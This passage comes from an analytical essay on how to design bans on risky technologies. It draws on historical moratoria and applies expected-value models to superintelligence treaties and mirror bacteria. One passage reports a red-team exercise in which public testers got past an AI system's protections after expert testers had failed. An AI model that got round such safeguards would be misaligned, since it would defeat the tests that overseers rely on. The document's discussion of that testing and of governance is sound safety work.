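A stated condition can raise q because researchers then know what they need to find out, and it lowers f if harmful technologies fail to meet it. Its effect on r depends on whether anyone can meet the condition and whether opponents will admit it when someone has.

In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, which governs the dumping of waste at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste until experts had assessed the risks. The experts reported in 1985 but reached no conclusion. The parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a new panel to also consider political, economic and social questions. According to Herzog and Parson, the panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant effects, but by then public pressure had turned most governments against dumping, and in 1993 the parties banned it.

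The whaling moratorium had a condition that scientists could meet. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits to zero from 1986 and to reassess them after a scientific report due in 1990. The report concluded that hunters could sustainably take whales from some stocks. The commission's majority then wanted new procedures to enforce any limits, and talks about them stalled. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

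The value of q was high for the narrow question of whether some stocks could survive hunting, but this hardly mattered because many members objected to killing whales at all. More precise drafting might have helped a little. A usable condition specifies what to measure, who will measure it and what result is good enough. It should also specify what happens if the experts can't agree by the deadline, such as a vote. No list of conditions can be complete, so they work better as one way to end a ban than as the only way.

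### The Antarctic mining prohibition

Mining in Antarctica has been subject to almost every arrangement discussed so far. In the 1970s, countries active there adopted a voluntary moratorium while they negotiated rules. By 1988 they had a convention that would have allowed mining under strict environmental conditions. Environmental groups campaigned to make the continent a "world park" instead, and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they wouldn't ratify the convention, which was enough to stop it from taking effect. A protocol signed in Madrid in 1991 then prohibited all mineral activity other than scientific research.

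This ban has no end date, although Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium and people often say that it expires in 2048. In that year, fifty years after the protocol came into force, only the procedure for amending the ban changes.

Until 2048, any amendment to the protocol needs the agreement of every state with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. From 2048, any one of those states can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the protocol's members, if that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. The amendment takes effect only when three quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all 26. Any amendment that allows mining must come with binding rules for deciding whether and how mining may happen.

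If each of the 26 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 26%. But the protocol also has a withdrawal clause, which the United States insisted on. If an amendment has not come into force within three years of its adoption, any member may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. (Herzog and Parson's summary says the three years start when a state proposes the amendment, but under the protocol they start at adoption.) One country's refusal to ratify could therefore block regulated mining and, five years after the conference, allow another country to mine without agreed rules.

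That looks like a serious flaw, since it raises f as well as r. Herzog and Parson argue in its defence that a stricter prohibition might not survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit. A government that can leave lawfully after a delay has less reason to cheat, and the delay gives the others time to negotiate.

Nobody has mined in Antarctica so far, and in 2016 the treaty's members reaffirmed their commitment to the mining ban. The ban has not been seriously tested, because companies can mine more cheaply elsewhere.

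### Who decides

Scientists who work on a technology understand it best, but they have the most to gain from resuming work on it. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. They extended it indefinitely, then ended it a year later in countries that had approved guidelines. Herzog and Parson report that most countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted specific rules, and that the risk assessment that the US National Institutes of Health had requested was unfinished. A critic wrote in *Nature* that many of the researchers had used the pause for "self-justification".

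In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government imposed its own pause on funding for some work on influenza and two other respiratory viruses. Officials expected to write a new policy in about a year, but it took them more than three.

In the model, r and f are both high if insiders capture the body and both low if opponents do. Countries opposed to whaling joined the whaling commission until they had the three-quarters majority needed to change catch limits. Herzog and Parson note that Japan has since recruited members for the other side. If each country has a vote and joining is easy, anyone with enough patience or money can try to change the result. Choosing some reviewers by lot, as González-Ricoy suggests for constitutional conventions, would make this harder.

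A reviewing body can also disappear. American regulations of 1975 allowed federal funding for some research on embryos if an ethics board reviewed each proposal. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980, and nobody renewed them. With no board to review proposals, the permission became a ban, which Congress made explicit in 1985 and lifted only in 1993. Drafters can guard against this by naming someone else to decide if the reviewers fail to meet.

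### The majority needed for release

Requiring more votes lowers both r and f. How much it lowers each depends on how well the voters can tell good technologies from harmful ones.

Suppose 15 reviewers vote independently on lifting a ban. Each has an 80% chance of voting for release if the technology is good and a 40% chance if it is harmful. With q at 0.9, and G and H from the first worked example, the results are:

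| Votes needed | r | f | Value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 21% | 23.5 |
| 10 of 15 | 94% | 3.4% | 38.9 |
| 12 of 15 | 65% | 0.2% | 29.0 |
| 15 of 15 | 3.5% | Almost zero | 1.6 |

Requiring two more votes prevents most wrongful releases and blocks very few good ones. Requiring unanimity makes the ban almost impossible to lift. If the possible damage were 10,000 instead of 200, 12 votes would be better than 10. Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so extra votes would catch fewer mistakes than in this example.

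#### Why better information can call for a higher threshold

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows why the prospect of learning more can strengthen the case for requiring a supermajority. In the paper's model, a group can adopt an irreversible project now, or wait and vote again once its members know how the project would affect them in the next period.

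Suppose there are 15 members. In each period, those the project suits gain 0.22 and everyone else loses 0.78. Members know whether it suits them now, and each has a 50% chance of it suiting them next period. A current winner therefore expects 0.22 now and −0.28 then, a total of −0.06, so it seems nobody should vote for the project.

Under simple majority rule, however, waiting is worse. There is about a 40% chance that at least eight of the other 14 members will be winners next time and impose the project whatever the remaining member wants. With that risk, waiting is worth about −0.09. Current winners therefore vote for a project that they expect to harm them, and it passes if there are eight of them. If adoption requires ten votes, a later majority is much less likely to impose the project. Waiting is then worth about −0.01, and nobody votes to go ahead.

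A higher threshold thus makes it safe to wait for information. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold for a large group lies between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds when members have an even chance of gaining and every level of cost is equally likely. A simple majority would be best if the group had to decide once and for all. The best rule moves closer to a simple majority as members have less left to learn about their own interests.

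Setting the threshold too low is also worse than setting it too high, and in this model even unanimity does better than a simple majority. If a group of at least 31 people has a 50% chance or less of being able to undo the project, the best threshold still lies between 7/11 and three quarters.

In the model, the option to wait can make a group worse off, although it never does so for the owner in the forest example. It lowers average welfare in groups of more than five, even under the best voting rule, partly because a bad project that has failed once gets a second chance.

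Voters in this model learn whether they personally will win or lose. The model therefore fits a technology that enriches some people at the expense of others better than one that might kill everybody, because with a potentially deadly technology the main uncertainty is about a fact that affects all voters alike.

#### When opinion merely fluctuates

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, reach a similar conclusion in a model without learning. A large electorate chooses between leaving, which is final, and remaining, which allows another vote. The share of people who would gain from leaving varies randomly between votes. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only when that share is large enough to make up for losing the chance to vote again.

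If people value each period 80% as much as the one before, the formula gives a threshold of about 69%, assuming every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The threshold rises to about 76% if they value it 90% as much.

A simple majority can also lead to a quick exit even when everyone would be better off never leaving. Voters who expect the others to leave soon anyway see little to gain by holding out, so they vote for whatever suits them today. A high enough threshold removes that expectation. Moldovanu and Rosar agree with Messner and Polborn that setting the threshold too low can do much more damage than setting it too high.

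They also consider a rule under which remaining becomes permanent too if it wins by a large enough margin. Nigel Farage, who campaigned for Brexit, seemed to have a similar rule in mind when he said a two-thirds vote to remain would end the matter but a 52% vote would not. In the model, this rule prevents the worst results of simple majority voting.

Applied to a technology ban, the same rule would let one landslide vote make the ban permanent. That may be reasonable if opinion only drifts back and forth, but it would ignore anything people learned afterwards. A milder rule would use a landslide to delay the next review, perhaps from ten years to 25. Holding fewer reviews would also slow the build-up of the risk of wrongly releasing the technology.

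These models support thresholds of roughly two thirds to three quarters under ordinary assumptions. They give little support to a rule that lets one country or a few legislators block release indefinitely, unless the possible damage is enormous.

### Exemptions for research

Exempting research is the most direct way to raise q, but drafters have to define what they are exempting. Herzog and Parson argue from the cloning debate that a broad prohibition stops valuable work, while a narrow one soon goes out of date. Researchers feared the 1998 Senate bill would stop valuable work, and scientists did develop cloning techniques that some of the narrower laws didn't cover.

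An exemption based on purpose is easy to abuse because outsiders have to judge intent. The whaling moratorium allows whaling for research, and Japan killed thousands of whales under this exemption. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for scientific research. Russian ships have also surveyed the Antarctic seabed for signs of oil and gas. Russia says this is science, but critics call it prospecting.

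The size of an intervention is easier to check. For solar geoengineering, Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed a moratorium on any intervention above a high limit, while research below a much lower limit could go ahead. They left anything between the two limits for later decisions. Herzog and Parson point out that small experiments reveal only part of what larger ones would do, so a limit that never moved would eventually stop researchers from learning more. They suggest that research programmes include breakpoints, where work stops unless somebody explicitly decides to continue, with tougher scrutiny at each larger scale.

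Limits on quantity work poorly for anything that reproduces, because a single cell might be enough to cause the disaster. A list of forbidden experiments, like the short one biologists drew up in 1974, is easier to enforce, provided that someone is responsible for updating it.

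## Apply the assessment to superintelligence and mirror bacteria

Superintelligence and mirror bacteria could both do irreversible damage on a global scale, but superintelligence has much larger possible benefits. If it went well, it might end most disease, while a mirror bacterium might make some drugs cheaper to produce. The world could therefore lose a great deal from a permanent ban on superintelligence but very little from one on mirror bacteria.

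### What the superintelligence proposals would prohibit

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for a conditional prohibition, which governments should not lift before there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in. The Statement doesn't say that governments must lift it once both conditions hold, and it names nobody to judge whether they do. Pollsters could measure public support, but scientists would have to agree about the safety and control of a system that nobody has built.

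A test could replace that consensus, but an unsafe system might pass it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have lifted its ban by mistake.

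Yudkowsky and Soares have published a full treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty has unlimited duration, and a single vote against an amendment defeats it. If the treaty's 15-member council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state objects within 90 days. If there were 190 member states and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the amendment would have a 15% chance of passing. If each state's chance of objecting were 0.1%, the amendment's chance of passing would be 83%.

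The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because the definition depends on what a system could do, such a system would remain illegal even if someone proved it would never harm anyone. The treaty is very hard to repeal, but the council can weaken it fairly easily by changing the limits on computing power, which takes a majority vote, or six votes if ten members are present.

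The ban is permanent as worded. The treaty's members would hold a review conference every three years, but only to check whether the treaty was achieving its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless seem to expect the ban to end. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and on another page of the site, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they write that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough".

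The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a later version in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that an executive council would govern the agreement by unanimous decision and that only the council could approve amendments. Its members would at first be the United States and China. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to lift the ban on a technology known to be good, the chance that both would agree would be 64%. Other countries could not lift the ban themselves or stop those two from lifting it too soon.

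MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much computation. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems for work such as medical diagnosis.

The full paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. They include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and a consensus that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence. They also include strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. Because these conditions appear in the paper's discussion but not in the draft agreement's articles, the ban would be legally permanent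 even though it is meant to be conditional.

MIRI wants a halt that could last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. It concedes that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. One objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. MIRI replies that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable of solving it may be too dangerous to build.

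The ban might also fail before anyone lifts it. According to MIRI, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, somebody could match today's forbidden systems in a little over four years with a training run too small to require monitoring. This is why both drafts restrict research as well as computing power.

#### A version with an end date

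Treaties rarely include conditions for ending them. Finke found none in comparable agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. Finke proposes a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or terminate it. Any member could leave on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

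The weak point is that a deadlock would apparently end the limit, even though Finke assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Letting a ban lapse that way makes sense only if the expected gain, G, already exceeds the expected harm, H, and governments that afraid would probably think H is larger.

| Proposal | Kind of prohibition | Who could lift it | If nobody acts |
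|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional | Nobody named | It continues |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Permanent | The members, if none objects | It continues |
| MIRI's draft | Permanent in law, conditional in purpose | The United States and China together | It continues |
| Finke's proposal | Moratorium | The members | It apparently ends |

Under the treaty and MIRI's draft, a country could also withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. Withdrawing would therefore not give its people a way to build superintelligence.

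### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if:

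(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The same figures give G and H for people alive now. A successful launch adds 1,360 years per person, and a disastrous one takes away 40. At a 20% risk of disaster, G is 0.8 × 1,360 = 1,088 years, and H is 0.2 × 40 = 8 years.

The 97% figure compares immediate release with a ban that nobody can ever lift, so it doesn't count against a shorter wait. Bostrom's next model allows people to delay the launch while research makes it safer. About 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed proportion. The launch date with the highest life expectancy is when the risk has fallen to:

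(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the present death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The variable s is the rate of safety progress, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The formula then gives about 19%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
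| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 5 years |

In the model, if safety progress is slow, launching is best even at a very high risk, because people gain little by waiting and keep dying while they wait. If progress is fast, waiting is worthwhile but soon becomes unnecessary. Never launching is best only if the risk is above about 97% and research can't reduce it. Caution is warranted at lower risks if people value later years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year and with no safety progress, never launching is already best at a 50% risk.

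In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. Under these models, it is often best to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months or years. A ban on development would prevent researchers from learning from such a system. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

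The benefits of superintelligence also depend on what people could achieve without it. If narrow medical AI, which MIRI's draft permits, raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 86%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait.

#### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom warned that a pause could become a permanent ban. One critic replied that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when there was a consensus either that superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The critic also dismissed several of Bostrom's other worries, such as secret development and continued progress in hardware, as descriptions of a failed pause.

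This describes how a pause should end but does not show that it would. Consensus might mean agreement between two governments under MIRI's draft or among all members under the treaty, and those give very different values of r. An assessor also has to estimate the value of the pause governments are likely to achieve, including the chance that it fails.

Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. Another reader noticed that killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then pass the test, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400). Almost nobody would accept that trade, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters, even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

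A third objection is that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify risking everything for a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might well have died out.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Bostrom admits that the promised analysis of future people's interests "might never get done". One defender of this focus argued that governments already act more as if they served their living citizens than all possible future people.

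That may be a fair description of governments, but it doesn't help a critic of permanent bans. The critic objects that a ban wrongs future generations, so supporting the objection with a calculation that gives those generations no weight would be inconsistent.

#### When future generations count

Suppose 100 people will live after us for each person alive today if superintelligence is never built, each for 80 years. For each person alive today, extinction would then destroy 8,000 years of future people's lives, as well as the 40 years that person has left. If superintelligence did not benefit those future people, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 1,360/9,400, or about 14%.

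But a superintelligence that extended our lives 35-fold would probably also improve our descendants' lives. The break-even risk would be 40% if it made their lives 1.5 times as valuable, and 90% if it made them ten times as valuable. As the number of descendants grows, the break-even risk approaches the share of the future's value that depends on superintelligence, which is a third in the first example and nine tenths in the second.

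Counting future generations therefore makes immediate release look worse, but it doesn't necessarily make a permanent ban look good, because later people would also lose the benefits of superintelligence. It supports a long delay much more clearly. Suppose that waiting 50 years would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. In Bostrom's model, people now alive would lose about 710 years each on average, since most of them would die before the launch. The wait would still be worthwhile if more than about 4,700 years of later life were at stake for each person now alive, the equivalent of about 60 later people living to 80.

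A ban works as a delay only if successors eventually launch the technology. Anyone who defends a ban as a 50-year delay therefore needs a reason to expect that someone will lift it after 50 years.

### The case against making mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had been interested in building mirror cells themselves. They warned that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering many of their defences, because immune systems often recognise bacteria by molecules of a particular handedness. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness.

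They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support attempts to make them. They thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away, so governments would have time to act before anyone had much to lose.

The scientists' proposal and the 2025 conference entreaty are both conditional prohibitions, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium. None of these is binding, so a willing funder or government could go ahead now. If countries adopted the condition separately, the least cautious country could decide for everyone. A treaty would make wrongful release less likely, but it would need to name someone to judge the evidence.

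#### Could successors learn that mirror bacteria are safe?

Researchers can learn a lot without making a mirror cell, such as by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. These experiments could reveal a danger fairly easily but are much less likely to establish safety, because a mirror bacterium would have to be harmless to a vast range of species and habitats. The learning chance, q, is therefore probably low.

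Successors could also make the bacteria less dangerous by developing mirror-image antibiotics, which should work on mirror bacteria much as the originals work on ordinary ones. These drugs could save patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field, so they would remove only part of the harm.

#### What would a permanent ban lose?

The main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to make mirror proteins and other mirror molecules for drugs. But chemists can already synthesise short mirror proteins without living cells, and enzymes may eventually help them make longer ones. If the bacteria were banned, we would lose only the advantage of growing these molecules over making them in other ways, and whatever biologists would learn from a living mirror cell.

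The hardest decision for drafters may be whether to ban a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome working in a test tube could make long mirror proteins much cheaper to produce, which would leave even less reason to want the whole organism, but it would also bring that organism much closer. Banning it would protect more people from wrongful release but would sacrifice some of the benefits that a narrow ban preserves, and a narrow ban gives up so little because it preserves them.

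### One table for both technologies

The figures in the next table are assumptions that show how the method works, not estimates. G and H are in years of life per person now alive. Each cell gives a central value and a plausible range.

For superintelligence, the central estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 20%, with a range from 5% to 90%. The second column adds the 100 later people for each living person. It assumes that superintelligence would make their lives 50% better, with a range from 0% to 100%.

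For mirror bacteria, the central estimate for the chance of serious harm is 70%, with a range from 30% to 95%. That harm would shorten the average living person's life by 20 years, with a range from 4 to 40. If the bacteria proved harmless, their advantage over other ways of making mirror molecules would be worth 0.01 years per person, or nearly four days, with a range from 0.001 to 0.1 years. These estimates leave out later generations because including them would mostly add to H.

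| | Superintelligence, people now alive | Superintelligence, later generations too | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, G | 1,088 (136 to 1,292) | 4,288 (136 to 8,892) | 0.003 (0.00005 to 0.07) |
| Expected harm, H | 8 (2 to 36) | 1,608 (402 to 7,236) | 14 (1.2 to 38) |
| Learning chance, q | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.8) | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.8) | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5) |
| Lifting chance, r | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) |
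| Wrongful-release chance, f | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5) | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5) | 0.01 (0.001 to 0.05) |
| **Results at the central values** | | | |
| Release now | 1,080 | 2,680 | −14 |
| A ban that nobody can lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ban that successors might lift | 260 | 708 | −0.14 |

The table excludes losses from delay, which would matter most in the first column. After a 20-year ban, only about 61% of the gain to people now alive would be left, because the people who would have received the rest would have died.

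#### Superintelligence: the risk, and whether the ban would end

If only living people count, release is better than a permanent ban at any risk up to 97%. Changing q, r or f within their ranges does not affect that comparison.

When later generations are counted, the result depends heavily on the risk. At a 20% risk, a ban that successors might lift beats release only if q × r is above 0.7. Even the highest values in both ranges give 0.56, which falls short of that. If research during the ban cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the threshold would fall to about 0.54.

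The next table shows which course is best at different levels of risk, again counting later generations. The second row raises r from 0.4 to 0.8. The third returns r to 0.4 but assumes that research during the ban would halve the risk.

| Assumptions | Release is best | A ban that successors might lift is best | A ban that nobody can lift is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | Below 39% | 39% to 44% | Above 44% |
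| The ban is easier to lift | Below 30% | 30% to 62% | Above 62% |
| Research halves the risk | Below 34% | 34% to 89% | Above 89% |

With the central values, a ban that successors might lift is best only in a very narrow range of risk, because successors are too unlikely to release a good technology and too likely to release a harmful one. Better terms for lifting the ban widen that range a good deal, and effective safety research widens it more.

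This also helps explain why someone can be almost certain that superintelligence built today would be fatal and still not want a permanent ban. If the risk is 95% and safety research makes no progress, a permanent ban is better than one that successors might lift, unless f is below about 0.8%. But if 80 years of research would cut the risk to 10%, the ban that successors might lift is worth about 740, even after allowing for the people who die in the meantime, while the permanent ban is still worth nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about eighty years makes sense on these assumptions, but the amendment rule in their treaty could prevent successors from ever using what they had learned.

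#### Mirror bacteria: the chance of harm, and the scope of the ban

Throughout the assumed ranges, a permanent ban on mirror bacteria is better than release. At the central values, release would be better only if the chance of serious harm fell below about 0.05%. With the largest benefit and the smallest damage in the ranges, that threshold rises to about 2.4%. These thresholds give a rough idea of how strong "compelling evidence" would need to be, and counting later generations would make the standard stricter.

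The ban gives up quasi-option value, but only 0.003 years of life per person, or about a day. That adds up to about 24 million years across the world's population, which would matter greatly to the patients who missed out. The loss is still thousands of times smaller than the expected harm.

Letting successors lift the ban is worthwhile only if f is below about 1 in 39,000. Few institutions are that reliable, so on these assumptions an entrenched ban has the higher expected value, provided that people who would ignore an ordinary ban would obey an entrenched one. Someone who cares about generational sovereignty might still prefer a ban that successors can lift. At the central value of f, choosing that ban would lose about 0.14 years per person, or seven weeks.

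The verdict would change quickly if drafters extended the ban to mirror molecules. G would rise because successors would lose the drugs as well as the organism, and H would fall because the molecules can't reproduce if they escape. A permanent ban could then become a serious mistake.
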